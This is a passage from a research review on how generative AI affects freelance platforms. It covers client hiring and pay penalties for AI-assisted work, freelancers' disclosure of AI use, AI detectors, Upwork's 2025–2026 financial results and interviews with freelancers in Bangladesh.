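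In *More, but Worse* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, clients who got the AI draft were 20% more likely to post a job, but each post was 18% less likely to lead to a hire, so total hires hardly changed (1.20 × 0.82 = 0.98). Each post also drew 5% more applications. For the translator who spends $1.80 on each bid and wins one job in twenty, these changes would raise the cost of bidding from $36 to about $46 for each job won. Wiles and Horton estimate that the total losses, including jobseekers' wasted time, were six times what clients saved by writing faster.

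Generic job posts also make letters less useful. If a post asks only for "an experienced developer for a modern website", a freelancer has nothing specific to respond to, and a careful letter will look much like a careless one.

### What clients use instead

Both Freelancer.com studies found that clients now give more weight to a freelancer's record on the platform. The platform calculates a reputation score from past work and reviews and sorts bids by it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as bidding $28 less before ChatGPT, and $46 less in 2024. Cui, Dias and Ye found that the link between reputation and getting a chat grew 22% stronger, but the link with getting hired did not change. Some of the increase may come from the number of bids rather than from distrust of letters. A client who gets 63 bids and reads only the first ten will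 favor people with high scores because the platform puts them at the top.

On Upwork, by contrast, Siddiq and Zhang found that track records count for less in fields exposed to AI. The two results may not conflict, because the Freelancer.com studies compare bidders for the same job, mostly in programming, which Siddiq and Zhang count as barely exposed.

Clients on Freelancer.com also did not become more sensitive to price. In both studies, bidding lower by a given amount raised a freelancer's chances of being hired about as much after AI writing tools arrived as before.

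Interviews are harder to fake than letters, but clients haven't clearly turned to them. The share of jobs in which a client chatted with at least one bidder did not change after Freelancer.com launched its tool. Automated interviews could make it affordable to talk to more people. Bloomberg Law's *Study Adds Nuance to AI Investment Debate* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 67,000 jobseekers to an AI voice interviewer, a human recruiter or a choice between them. The human recruiters compared unfavorably, but the jobseekers were applying to a recruitment firm, not bidding on freelance projects.

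*AI on the Labour Market*, an article by the Belgian bank BNP Paribas Fortis, cites simulations in which applicants were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted when the language model screening their résumé had also written it than when a person had written it. A client who lets a chatbot rank bids may therefore favour freelancers who used the same chatbot. AI screening can also put people off. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, about a quarter fewer took part when the researchers told them that AI would do the matching.

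A paid trial is the hiring test closest to the job itself. In Vaccari's model, strong candidates prefer to prove themselves through work that AI can't easily do for them, such as a supervised trial, and rely on polished documents only when the trial is too short to show their ability. Galdin and Silbert also suggest short trial contracts, but neither paper tests them. Because of their cost, trials make more sense for larger projects. Paying three programmers $60 each for a one-hour test adds 30% to the price of a $600 page but only 3% to a $6,000 project. The client also has to watch the work, at least on a call, because otherwise an AI agent could do the test as easily as it writes the cover letter.

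Evaluators in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues were willing to pay about 6% more for outside evidence, such as a background check, when the writer had used ChatGPT ($39.37 compared with $37.27). This small increase suggests that most clients won't spend much more on checking.

### Newcomers without a record

Newcomers gain the least when clients rely on ratings. Galdin and Silbert estimate that before ChatGPT, clients would pay about $87 more for a freelancer with a high reputation than for one with no previous hires on the platform, all else equal. To offset this on price alone, a newcomer would have had to bid about $62 against a rival's $149.

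A good letter could once make up for a missing record. When each point of a letter's score was worth $9, moving from an average letter to a perfect one was worth roughly $118. At the 2024 value of $3 a point, the same improvement is worth about $35, which isn't enough. Newcomers also face more competition from each other, because bids from people without a previous hire rose from 13% of the total to 21%.

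Even so, clients may not hire fewer newcomers overall. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the split of hires between groups that clients can see, such as new and established freelancers, changed little. Hiring shifted much more between able and less able people within each group. If so, the newcomers who lose the most are the skilled ones, because clients can no longer tell them apart from other newcomers. But the simulation holds clients' preference for a good record fixed, while in the real market they gave more weight to reputation.

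## Experiments on how clients judge and pay for AI-assisted work

A freelancer who wins a job may also use AI to do it. A client who knows or suspects this may think less of the work or the freelancer, or pay less, and any of these reactions can occur without the others. To study them separately, researchers show people the same work, or the same description of a worker, and randomly choose whom to tell that AI was involved.

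### Clients mostly cannot tell

In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) tested whether managers at a large consulting firm could recognize AI-assisted work. Two master's students wrote four research briefs of the kind consultants send to potential clients, first without AI and then revised with ChatGPT. Ninety-two managers compared the two versions of one or two briefs. Of the 49 who knew nothing about how the students had worked, 38 thought ChatGPT had contributed to the AI-assisted version, and 36 thought the same of the version written without it.

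These managers suspected most work whether or not it was AI-assisted, so their suspicion is very weak evidence of AI use. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, a study of freelance work by Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), 79% of freelancers said they used AI. If a client who judged work as those managers did received 100 pieces, 79 of them AI-assisted, the client would suspect about 61 of those and 15 of the other 21. About 80% of the suspected work would then be AI-assisted, compared with 79% of all the work.

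Clients seem aware that their ability to spot AI is limited. Those Hwang and colleagues surveyed rated their confidence in doing so at 3.1 out of 5. Freelancers think clients are better at it, and nearly two-thirds believed clients could identify AI use most of the time just by looking at the work. One freelancer said that if a client doesn't mention it, "I assume that's a silent 'yes'."

Telling people how the work was done helps only partly. Of the 43 managers who were told, 19 still thought the students had used ChatGPT on the version written without it. These managers had never worked with the students, just as a new client has never worked with the freelancer. A new client may therefore not believe a translator who truthfully says they work entirely by hand.

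### The same work with an AI label

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. Dataconomy reports that competence ratings fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, while ratings of the code itself hardly differed (7.02 compared with 6.90, a gap that could be due to chance). Competence ratings fell by 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men.

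With images, the label lowered ratings of the work too. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues told some people that a professional designer had made an image with traditional software, and others that the designer had used a generative AI tool. Those told about the AI tool rated the same images 0.92 points lower on a ten-point quality scale, and 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on seven-point scales for novelty and appeal.

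A reviewer can check whether code works however it was written, but an image may appeal to people partly because they think a person made it. Other studies also suggest that reactions to AI use depend on the type of work. Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people criticized the use of AI for practical tasks such as writing code far less than its use for social ones. Hwang and Yang (2025), in *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure*, report that disclosing AI use hurts creators but benefits non-creative freelancers.

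AI-assisted work can still get higher ratings when the people judging it know that AI was used. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, managers who didn't know how the students had worked rated the AI-assisted briefs 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among managers who did know, the lead was about 0.17 points, though the difference between the two groups of managers could be due to chance. The AI-assisted briefs were always second drafts, so some of the lead may come from revision alone.

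People also judge workers whose output they never see. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments on this in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. The participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

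*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust, involving more than 5,000 people. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that clients placed 20% less trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI.

### Pay cuts of a quarter or more

Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) studied pay in 11 experiments with 3,846 people, reported in *The AI Penalization Effect*. In the first, participants imagined running a small business that usually paid designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work on an advertisement. They then chose a price for a new designer who expected to need an hour. Some also read that the designer had asked to use AI and that they, as the owner, had agreed. The table shows the result of this experiment and three other results.

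| What people decided | AI not mentioned | AI used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a new designer (imagined) | $47 | $33 | −30% |
| Bonus for a freelancer whose ad was as good as earlier ones (imagined) | $27 | $15 | −44% |
| Price for a designer they had worked with for four years (imagined) | $53 | $40 | −25% |
| Bonus for the writer of a real social media post | $3.27 | $2.28 | −30% |

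For the last row, Kim and colleagues paid gig workers to write posts advertising a fictional coffee maker, and chose four of similar length and quality. Each of 505 people then read one post and set a bonus of up to $5 for its writer. The researchers assigned the AI label at random, whether or not the writer had used AI, and paid each writer the average bonus. In a similar experiment, 140 people divided $1 among all four writers. The two with the AI label got $0.35 between them, and the other two got $0.65.

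In the first experiment, offers also varied much more when the designer used AI. Some clients would presumably cut the price sharply and others hardly at all, so the averages are a poor guide to how any one client will react.

A freelancer can cut a price by 30% and still earn more per hour. If the price of the $600 booking page falls to $420 and AI cuts the job from 10 hours to 5, the effective hourly rate rises from $60 to $84. The 5 hours saved are worth $300 at the old rate, and the client gets $180 of that, a pass-through of 60%. If AI saves only 2 hours, the effective rate falls to $52.50. On an hourly contract, a 30% rate cut comes on top of the lost hours, so the freelancer earns only $210 for 5 hours at $42.

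In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Readers rated the AI-labeled story lower, but were willing to spend just as much money and effort to finish reading it. They were buying something for themselves, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants were deciding what another person should earn. A client does both, and a firm that mainly wants a working page may behave more like the readers.

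### Why people pay less

Doubt about quality may be one reason, but it can't be the only one. In the second row of the table, every participant read that the advertisement was as good as earlier ones. In the last row, the same posts earned less with an AI label than without one.

Clients might also see the need for help as a sign of weak skills. To test this, Kim and colleagues varied whether the imagined designer had help. Participants offered $35.30 when the designer worked with AI, $53.60 when they worked with another designer and $48.60 when they worked alone, so participants didn't object to help in general. But the higher offer for two designers may simply cover the second designer's pay.

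Kim and colleagues think AI users are paid less because they seem to deserve less credit. In one experiment, they asked participants how much credit the designer deserved, and lower credit accounted for $6.33 of an $11 gap in pay. However, participants answered after setting the price, so some may have been justifying their decision.

People also assume that AI users worked less. Yang and colleagues asked the managers to guess how many hours the students had spent on each brief. Managers who knew which version was AI-assisted guessed about 27% fewer hours for it than for the other, while those who didn't know gave similar guesses for both. The AI-assisted version had actually taken longer, because the students made it by revising a finished brief. The guesses averaged about 16 hours per brief, pulled up by a few of up to 200 hours, although the students spent only 38.5 hours on all eight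 briefs combined. A client who judges an hourly bill by looking at the work could easily misjudge the hours too.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that people who read that someone had used AI saw this as a less typical way to do the job, then saw the person as less committed to the work and less authentic, and trusted them less. Commitment here includes both effort and responsibility, so the result doesn't separate perceived laziness from a perceived lack of accountability.

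Finally, clients may feel that they should get a share of the time AI saves. Kim and colleagues' participants cut the price even when the designer expected to need an hour with or without AI, so there was no saving to share. Those who set real bonuses were spending the researchers' money, so they had nothing to gain from a cut. This suggests that people penalize AI use for reasons beyond their own savings, although participants may not have believed that a designer with AI needed the full hour.

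Another experiment fits the sharing explanation better. Participants imagined that their employees had become slightly more productive. When told nothing about the cause, 79% would raise pay, but only 52% would when the main cause was AI tools that the business had provided. An owner who bought the tools has some claim to the gain, but freelancers usually buy their own tools.

An experiment would have to vary AI use and hours independently to separate these reasons. Suppose clients pay $300 for 5 hours of work by hand. If they also pay $300 for 5 hours with AI, they are paying for time. If they pay only $250, the $50 difference reflects something else, such as credit or trust. Kim and colleagues deliberately held effort constant and left this question to later research.

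### Telling the client or keeping quiet

Of the 41 freelancers Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only if the client asked, 5 always disclosed it openly and 3 never did. The rest decided case by case or presented AI as a minor tool, like a spell-checker. In the surveys, 26% of clients expected freelancers to raise the subject themselves, but only 9% of freelancers said they would.

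Most of them didn't mention AI because they thought it was too ordinary, not because they feared a bad reaction. Some took the nature of the job as permission to use it. One said that if a client wants 500 Excel tasks by next Wednesday, "that's a clear green light for AI."

Hwang and colleagues showed clients' written AI policies to another 100 freelancers and found that the two sides understood them differently. Freelancers thought they could do more with AI than clients intended when a policy banned it or limited it to minor tasks, and less when a policy encouraged it. Freelancers saw drafting an email as a minor task, but clients saw it as major if the email went to a customer. Clients also saw generating ideas as major, while many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor.

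Some "no AI" policies allowed AI for drafting or administrative work, so it helps to ask about specific uses, such as proofreading or a first draft, before starting. Freelancers who had previously worked under a written AI policy interpreted new ones more accurately.

Careful wording does not seem to prevent disclosure of AI use from reducing trust. Ober reports that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed the result. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Disclosure may also reduce recommendations. In an experiment that the software company Atlassian describes in *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, office workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-visibility project if the colleague disclosed AI use. Freelancers who find work through referrals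 could lose more from missed recommendations than on the job itself.

Suppose the programmer can get $600 for the booking page by keeping quiet about AI use and $420 by disclosing it, and a client who finds out later refuses to pay. Keeping quiet then earns more on average only if the chance of discovery is below 30%. If discovery would also cost the programmer $1,400 in future profit from the same client, the limit drops to 9%. If, in addition, the client would cut the price by only 10% after disclosure, it drops to 3%.

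The chance of discovery is probably low. Clients are poor at recognizing AI use, and none of the freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' interviews mentioned a direct conflict with a client over it. But this calculation covers only money. A freelancer who denies using AI when the client asks, or uses it where the contract forbids it, is deceiving the client even if discovery is unlikely.

Agreeing on the price first may limit pay cuts for AI-assisted work. Kim and colleagues had participants set a bonus for an in-house web designer who usually got $100 for such tasks. The part of the cut explained by participants giving the designer less credit averaged about $27 when the bonus was only customary and $17 when the designer's contract guaranteed it. This difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that a freelancer with an agreed fixed price is safer than one who depends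 on bonuses or has to renegotiate.

Having to disclose AI use can also change the work. Jussupow and colleagues asked design students to make two AI images on the theme of beauty, and to assume that viewers would not know the first was made with AI but would know the second was. Many students aimed for realism in the first image and tried to hide errors. In the second, they more often chose surreal or obviously artificial styles. Viewers found the second images more novel but less appealing. All the students made the images in this order, so practice may explain part of the change. A client who wants realistic product pictures would probably prefer the first approach.

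### AI detectors in a dispute

A client who suspects AI use may run the text through an AI detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote it. Hwang and colleagues found that freelance platforms offered no such tool, so clients have to find their own.

Detectors can miss AI text and can also flag text that a person wrote. How often an accusation is wrong depends on how many freelancers break a client's ban on AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 90% of AI-written texts and 5% of human-written ones. If one freelancer in ten breaks the ban, then among 1,000 texts the detector correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, so a third of the accused are innocent. If half of them break it, the detector correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 25, so about 5% of the accused are innocent. A client whose freelancers rarely break the ban should therefore trust a positive result less.

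Even a correct result may not settle the dispute, because it can't show whether the freelancer used AI in a way the client had ruled out. Clients and freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' surveys agreed that proofreading and grammar checks were minor uses of AI, but a text heavily corrected this way might still look like AI writing. Dated drafts and a record of changes would be better evidence of how the freelancer worked.

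The freelancers interviewed believed that a client could end the contract or demand a refund over AI use. Most said they would accept this, or file a dispute with little hope that the platform would side with them. On Upwork, an AI detector result would probably matter more on fixed-price contracts, because clients can't dispute the quality of hourly work.

### Clients and managers who want AI

Many clients want freelancers to use AI. In Hwang and colleagues' survey, 81% encouraged it in some form, including 39% who wanted freelancers to use it as much as possible, while 14% discouraged it entirely. These figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, probably only about 64 of the 145 clients answered this question. Hardly any posts on Freelancer.com forbade AI, and AI-related postings on Upwork offer larger budgets than other work at nearly the same hourly rate.

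Clients may encourage freelancers to use AI and still pay less for the work, because they expect AI to make it cheaper. The Upwork figures give some reason to doubt a general discount of 30%, but those clients were looking for AI skills. A client who expected handmade illustrations might react differently.

Evaluators' own use of AI also affects their judgments. In one of Reif and colleagues' experiments, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and earned more if the person they chose did well. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it every day. In another experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited it, such as sending personalized emails, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited to them. A summary of the research from the Fuqua School of Business, *Should You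 Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, says that the bias disappears when evaluators are frequent AI users.

Schilke and Reimann, however, found a loss of trust even among people who often used AI. Both results can be true, because choosing someone for a task that suits AI is different from trusting someone who has just admitted to using it. Glessmer (2025), quoting their paper, notes that people with a positive attitude to AI reacted less strongly, but familiarity alone made no difference.

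Using AI doesn't always make people more generous toward others who use it. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment, workers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see it. Some of the same workers later scored other people's profiles and were paid more for accurately predicting how well each person would do on a second job. They still gave lower scores to people who had relied more on AI. This may not be pure prejudice, since an evaluator comparing two equally accurate people might reasonably think the one who followed the AI more often added less.

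Managers can find AI useful but not trust it enough to allow it. Managers in Yang and colleagues' study rated ChatGPT's usefulness for writing briefs at 5.1 out of 7 and its risks, mainly errors and leaks of confidential information, at 4.6 out of 5. Their willingness to let analysts use it averaged only 2.5 out of 5. Among managers who didn't know how the students had worked, those who worried more about the risks were much less willing to allow it. This link disappeared among managers who did know. Disclosure may therefore reduce the credit a freelancer gets but help them win a cautious client's permission to use AI.

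### From imagined workers to finished work

Most of these results come from people who read a few sentences about a stranger. Reif told Dolan that the effects might be weaker when the evaluator knows the person. Kim and colleagues' participants cut the price by about as much for a designer they were told they had known for four years, but reading that you have worked with someone isn't the same as having received dozens of jobs from them on time.

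The experiments with finished work are a better guide, but their results are mixed. An AI label barely changed ratings of code and lowered ratings of images. The AI-assisted consulting briefs kept part of their lead. A client with a booking page can also see whether customers manage to book, which matters more to the business than how the programmer wrote the page. A large penalty is therefore less likely for work that the client can test. The penalty probably carries over better for illustrations or stories, whose value depends partly on who made them.

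The experiments show that people will cut workers' real bonuses because of a label saying they used AI. But the bonuses were at most $5, and the people setting them were not buying anything. A real client usually agrees on a price before the work starts, may never learn about the AI, and can lose a good freelancer by paying too little. AI can also make the work faster or better, but Kim and colleagues excluded those gains to isolate the effect of the label. The 30% cut is therefore weak evidence of what clients on a freelance platform would do.

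A platform could test how clients respond to knowing about AI use by asking freelancers about it on each job, showing the answer to a random half of clients, and comparing prices, ratings and repeat hires between the two groups. No published experiment appears to have done this with real freelance contracts.

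## Company accounts, buyers' spending and new contract work

The estimates of lost job posts stop in 2023, while Upwork's quarterly results run to September 2026. The results cover everything clients spend through the company, and securities law gives Upwork a strong reason to get the totals right. But they have no comparison group, so they can't show what clients would have spent without AI. The explanations for the numbers come from executives, who have an interest in telling investors that a fall is temporary.

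### A tenth less spending than a year earlier

Upwork (2026) reported gross services volume (GSV) of $914 million for the third quarter of 2026. GSV is the total that clients spend through the platform before it takes its share. Hayden Brown, the chief executive, told investors that the third-quarter figure was above the company's forecast. It was about 10% lower than a year earlier, calculated from Upwork's other figures.

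Upwork had 763,000 active clients at the end of June 2026, and they had spent an average of $5,230 each (Upwork, 2026). That average must cover about a year, because second-quarter gross services volume was $966 million, or $1,267 per client. Multiplying the number of clients by their average spending gives $3.99 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. Upwork reported $1.95 billion for January to June, which leaves $2.04 billion for the second half of 2025, or about $1.02 billion a quarter.

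The number of active clients in September can be estimated the same way. Replacing the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026 brings the yearly total to about $3.89 billion. Dividing that by the latest average of $5,418 per client gives roughly 717,000 clients. Upwork had 794,000 a year earlier (Upwork, 2025), so the number also fell by about 10%.

| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
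|---|---|---|---|
| GSV | $986 million | $966 million | $914 million |
| Change in GSV from a year earlier | about 0% | −4% | about −10% |
| Change in Upwork's revenue | +1% | −2% | −8% |
| Change in GSV per active client | +5% | +5% | +8% |

At its investor day in November 2025, Upwork forecast that GSV would grow by 4–6% in 2026 and revenue by 6–8% (Upwork, 2025). StockStory's *Upwork's (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026) reports that the company now expects fourth-quarter revenue of about $173 million, 12.8% less than a year before. If that is right, revenue for 2026 will be about 5% below 2025. Upwork got the direction wrong even though it can see every job post and payment on its platform, so its current predictions about AI deserve some caution too.

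### How spending per client can rise while spending falls

Upwork leads its results with average spending per client of $5,418, a record and the ninth quarterly rise in a row. Brown attributes the rise to existing clients doing more on the platform and to a shift toward higher-value work. But the average also rises when clients who spend less leave.

Suppose a platform has ten clients. Six small firms spend $500 a year each and four larger ones spend $12,000 each, so the total is $51,000 and the average is $5,100. If one small firm stops hiring freelancers and uses an AI tool instead, the nine remaining clients spend $50,500, an average of $5,611. Spending per client rises by 10%, although no client spends more and freelancers earn less in total.

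This explanation alone could account for Upwork's figures. Over the year to September 2026, the number of clients fell by about 77,000 and their total yearly spending fell by about $113 million. Those drops would result if 77,000 clients who each spent about $1,500 a year had left and the rest had spent the same as before. In reality, some clients joined, some left and some changed their budgets, and the totals don't show how many did each.

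The yearly average of $5,418 is also slow to reflect changes, because it still includes the last quarter of 2025, when clients spent about $1.02 billion. Third-quarter GSV divided by the number of active clients was about $1,275, compared with about $1,283 a year earlier, so spending per client had hardly changed in the most recent quarter.

PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026) presents the second-quarter figures as a sign that the remaining clients are buying more substantial projects. Brown made the same case on the August results call, transcribed by Stock Alarm (2026). She cited a record average of 100 hours per hourly contract as evidence that the change was not just a shift in the mix of clients. But losing short contracts would also raise that average. For example, five contracts of 20 hours and five of 150 hours average 85 hours, and losing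 two of the short ones raises the average to about 101. To show that projects are getting longer, Upwork would have to compare similar clients or similar jobs over time.

The number of very large contracts is better evidence, because it doesn't rise when small clients leave. Upwork reported that the number of contracts of $100,000 or more increased by 7% in the third quarter. Some of the increase may come from inflation, which pushes a few contracts over a fixed threshold every year, and from Upwork's expansion into other kinds of staffing for large companies. Still, demand for very large contracts seems to have grown while total demand shrank.

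### Contracts under $500

Upwork's executives say most of the weakness is in small contracts. On the May results call, transcribed by Intrinsic Alpha (2026), Brown said faster adoption of AI had reduced activity in contracts of $500 or less since late February. In August she said the automation of very simple work had sped up again. In the earlier research on job posts, the shortest jobs also fell most.

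A platform can lose many small contracts with little effect on its total spending. Suppose clients sign 700 contracts at $200 and 300 at $3,000, for a total of $1.04 million. If AI replaces a fifth of the small ones, the platform loses 14% of its contracts but less than 3% of its GSV. The average contract grows by 13%, from $1,040 to $1,177. Upwork's own GSV per contract rose by 9% in the third quarter, to a record high. Such a loss would hurt freelancers who rely on small jobs, including newcomers who need a first rating, much more than it would hurt Upwork's revenue.

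Upwork estimated how much business it could lose to AI by having a language model split the jobs on its platform into tasks and classify each by whether AI could do it. Erica Gessert, the chief financial officer, said in May that the automatable tasks made up about 10% of gross services volume (GSV), down from 11% a year before, and were concentrated in the smallest jobs. She expected the share to keep falling.

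The falling share is not very reassuring, though, because Brown attributed it to exposed work leaving the platform. If AI can do $11 of every $100 of work and $2 of that leaves, the exposed share of the remaining work falls to about 9%. If AI then learns to do another $5 worth, the share rises to about 14%. An analyst on the call asked what would stop the 10% from becoming 15% or 20% as models improve. Brown answered that Upwork was moving toward larger and AI-related projects, which describes the company's strategy but not what AI will be able to do.

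The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the later fall in GSV. In the first quarter, 10% of GSV was about $99 million. By the third quarter, GSV was $72 million lower, although it had risen over the same months of 2025. If automation of the exposed tasks explained the whole drop, nearly three-quarters of that work would have disappeared in six months. Brown said in August that the losses Upwork expected were arriving sooner, but a decline that fast is unlikely. So either AI is replacing work that Upwork considered safe, or much of the fall has other causes.

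### Search traffic, the economy and Upwork's own choices

Upwork names several other causes. In May, Brown said worries about war had slowed higher-value contracts, which AI was not thought to be replacing. Gessert said customers had mentioned tariffs, energy prices and high interest rates. Very small businesses had cut back most, and some told Upwork that their own customers were spending on food and gas instead of on what the businesses sell.

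These causes overlap with AI. Gessert said some of the smallest customers had turned to AI tools because money was tight. A firm that would have paid $300 for a brochure in a good year might try a chatbot in a bad one, find the result good enough and never come back. An economic recovery would then bring back only part of the lost work.

Upwork is also getting less traffic from Google, where many new clients used to find it by searching for phrases like "hire a logo designer". Brown said that Google has changed its results page so that far fewer searches lead people to a business's website, and that the damage to Upwork grew in the second quarter. Upwork expected the problem to get worse through the end of 2026 and planned to spend an extra $5 million to $10 million on marketing. In November, Brown added that people increasingly ask AI assistants instead of using a search engine.

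AI is therefore behind some of this loss too, but the effect on freelancers is different. When a client gets a logo from an image generator, no freelancer gets the job, whereas a client who never comes across Upwork may still hire a designer through a friend or another platform, in which case only Upwork loses business. Fewer new clients would also raise average spending if first-time clients tend to start with small jobs, though Brown said that spending per new client had grown as well.

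Upwork says it now puts client value ahead of volume, and Brown listed this strategy among the reasons for the fall in client numbers. Its main product for larger small businesses is a paid plan called Business Plus. GSV from the plan grew by 132% in the year to the third quarter and reached about $73 million, or 8% of the total. That is about $42 million more than a year earlier, but not all of the increase is new spending on Upwork, because only 40% of the plan's active clients made their first Upwork purchase through it and the rest were already using the platform.

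Upwork also takes a larger share of a shrinking total. In the second quarter, GSV fell by 3.6%, while GSV minus Upwork's revenue fell by 4.1%. Freelancers' payments for subscriptions and for Connects, the tokens they bid with, made up 15% of revenue, or about $29 million. Asked about these charges, Brown said that where freelancers far outnumber jobs, the company has room to adjust its prices in ways that both help its revenue and improve how freelancers are matched to clients. A writer in a crowded field may therefore pay more to compete for fewer jobs, a cost that hourly rates don't include.

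All of these explanations predict fewer small clients, so the totals can't distinguish between them. A breakdown by field and by type of client would help. For instance, automation should reduce work in writing and simple design more than in video editing, while a loss of search traffic should reduce new clients in every field and have little effect on established ones.

### How much AI-related work has replaced

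Upwork also points to growth in AI-related work. Up to the second quarter, it counted spending on jobs whose posts explicitly asked for AI. Growth in that spending slowed from about 50% in the last quarter of 2025 to 40% and then 22%. By then, the spending was running at $330 million a year. Brown argued that this count had become too low because clients now take AI use for granted. In a survey, nearly half of freelancers said their latest job was AI-related, but only 16% of such jobs mentioned AI in the post.

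The survey shows that AI use is common, but it doesn't show that AI created the jobs. A translator who corrects a machine draft may call the work AI-related even if the client would have bought the same translation in 2021, probably at a higher price.

In the third quarter, Upwork instead reported GSV from what it calls "AI-skilled talent", which rose by 55% to $112 million. The name suggests that this figure counts the work of freelancers with AI skills, whatever the job post asked for. A jump from $82 million to $112 million in one quarter also seems unlikely under the old definition, because growth had been slowing for half a year. The two growth rates, 22% and 55%, therefore don't show a recovery.

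Taken at face value, the new figure implies that spending on AI-skilled freelancers rose by about $40 million over the year, from $72 million. Spending on other freelancers fell by about $145 million, or 15%, from roughly $947 million to $802 million. The increase offset a little over a quarter of that drop. That share may be overstated, because a web developer who adds AI skills to a profile could move all of their existing work into the AI-skilled group without earning anything extra.

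### New kinds of jobs

AI strategy and consulting is the fastest-growing category Upwork has named. Freelancers in this category advise firms on where to use AI and help them set it up. Spending on it grew by just over 50% in the year to the second quarter. Brown said small businesses can easily get the technology but struggle to find people who know how to apply it to their industry. This work favors freelancers who already know a trade, such as an accountant who can judge which bookkeeping steps are safe to automate.

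More clients also come to Upwork with something they have already started with AI. Brown gave "turn my vibe-coded concept into a production website" and "humanize the translation output from this AI" as typical requests. (Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain descriptions, with little attention to the code itself.) Repair work is a poor fit for a fixed price because freelancers can't tell how bad the code is until they read it. It also tends to be a smaller job than the one it replaces. If correcting a machine translation takes 4 hours and translating the document from scratch took 10, a client paying $40 an hour now pays $160 instead of $400.

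Upwork is also preparing to sell the work of AI agents supervised by freelancers, which it was testing with customers in the spring. Brown told investors that this would keep spending on the platform even as the work is automated, since the client still pays through Upwork. How much spending stays depends on the price. If supervising the agent takes a translator 2 of the original 10 hours at the same rate, the client pays $80 plus the cost of the agent, instead of $400. To earn as much as before, the translator would need five times as many jobs or a much higher rate.

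Agents have also started to act for clients. Brown said that some had tried to hire people on Upwork's website but couldn't get far because of its restrictions. In August the company opened a connection, based on a standard called the Model Context Protocol, that lets a client's AI tool write a job post and look for freelancers, and lets freelancers send proposals from their own tools. Spending on work that began this way grew by more than 150% in October. That figure is hard to interpret without a starting amount, since a rise from $100,000 to $250,000 would be growth of 150%. Agents that can easily compare hundreds of profiles could make price matter more, or they could make better use of long work histories that busy clients don't read. It is too early for evidence of either effect.

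On November 2, 2026, Upwork opened a public test of Upwork Now, which connects clients and their AI agents with freelancers who are online and can start immediately. For example, an agent that can't resolve a tax question might bring in an accountant for half an hour. Such work pays off only if the rate makes up for unpaid waiting time. An accountant who stays available for 4 hours and gets 90 minutes of paid work at $60 an hour earns $90, or $22.50 for each hour on call. Freelancers who can do other work while they wait lose less income.

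Some of the growth Upwork reports does not come from freelance work. Its subsidiary Lifted, which serves large companies, also acts as an employer of record, a firm that legally employs a worker on the client's behalf and handles pay and taxes. Spending on this service grew by 29% in the year to the second quarter, and in November Upwork announced it was buying WorkMotion, a company in the same business. Brown has said that only a tenth of what large companies spend on temporary and outside labor has gone to freelancers, and that Upwork wants to serve the rest. As Lifted grows, GSV will become a worse measure of how freelancers are doing, because it still includes what a company spends on a designer after moving them from a freelance contract to temporary employment.

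Upwork may also earn money from AI developers. In May, Brown said several companies had approached it about data, because developers now want to train AI agents on records of real work from start to finish, not just finished text or code. Upwork receives about 3 million job posts a year in more than 125 categories. She said pilots were under way but it was too soon to know what the company would offer. The records would come from work that freelancers have done, so having a say in this and a share of the money could matter as much to them as any new category of job.

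## Interviews, surveys and billing rules: pricing in practice

Interviews can show how a client and a freelancer settle on a price once both know that AI can do part of the job, though mostly from the freelancer's side. Upwork's accounts, which total what clients spend, can't show this. Surveys cover more people but use simpler questions, usually about rates and income. Platforms and professional bodies also have rules on using AI and charging for time, which limit what a freelancer can do with the hours saved.

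### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

Naim Bin Hasan, a Syracuse University researcher who had freelanced for three years, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. They worked in design, software, marketing and writing on freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Most were young, and 25 were students.

Of the 30, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 thought it was mainly replacing work other than their own: five named the work of beginners or people who don't update their skills, three named basic tasks such as simple logos, and three named other fields. One web developer thought that AI was very bad for designers and writers but that web work was still in high demand.

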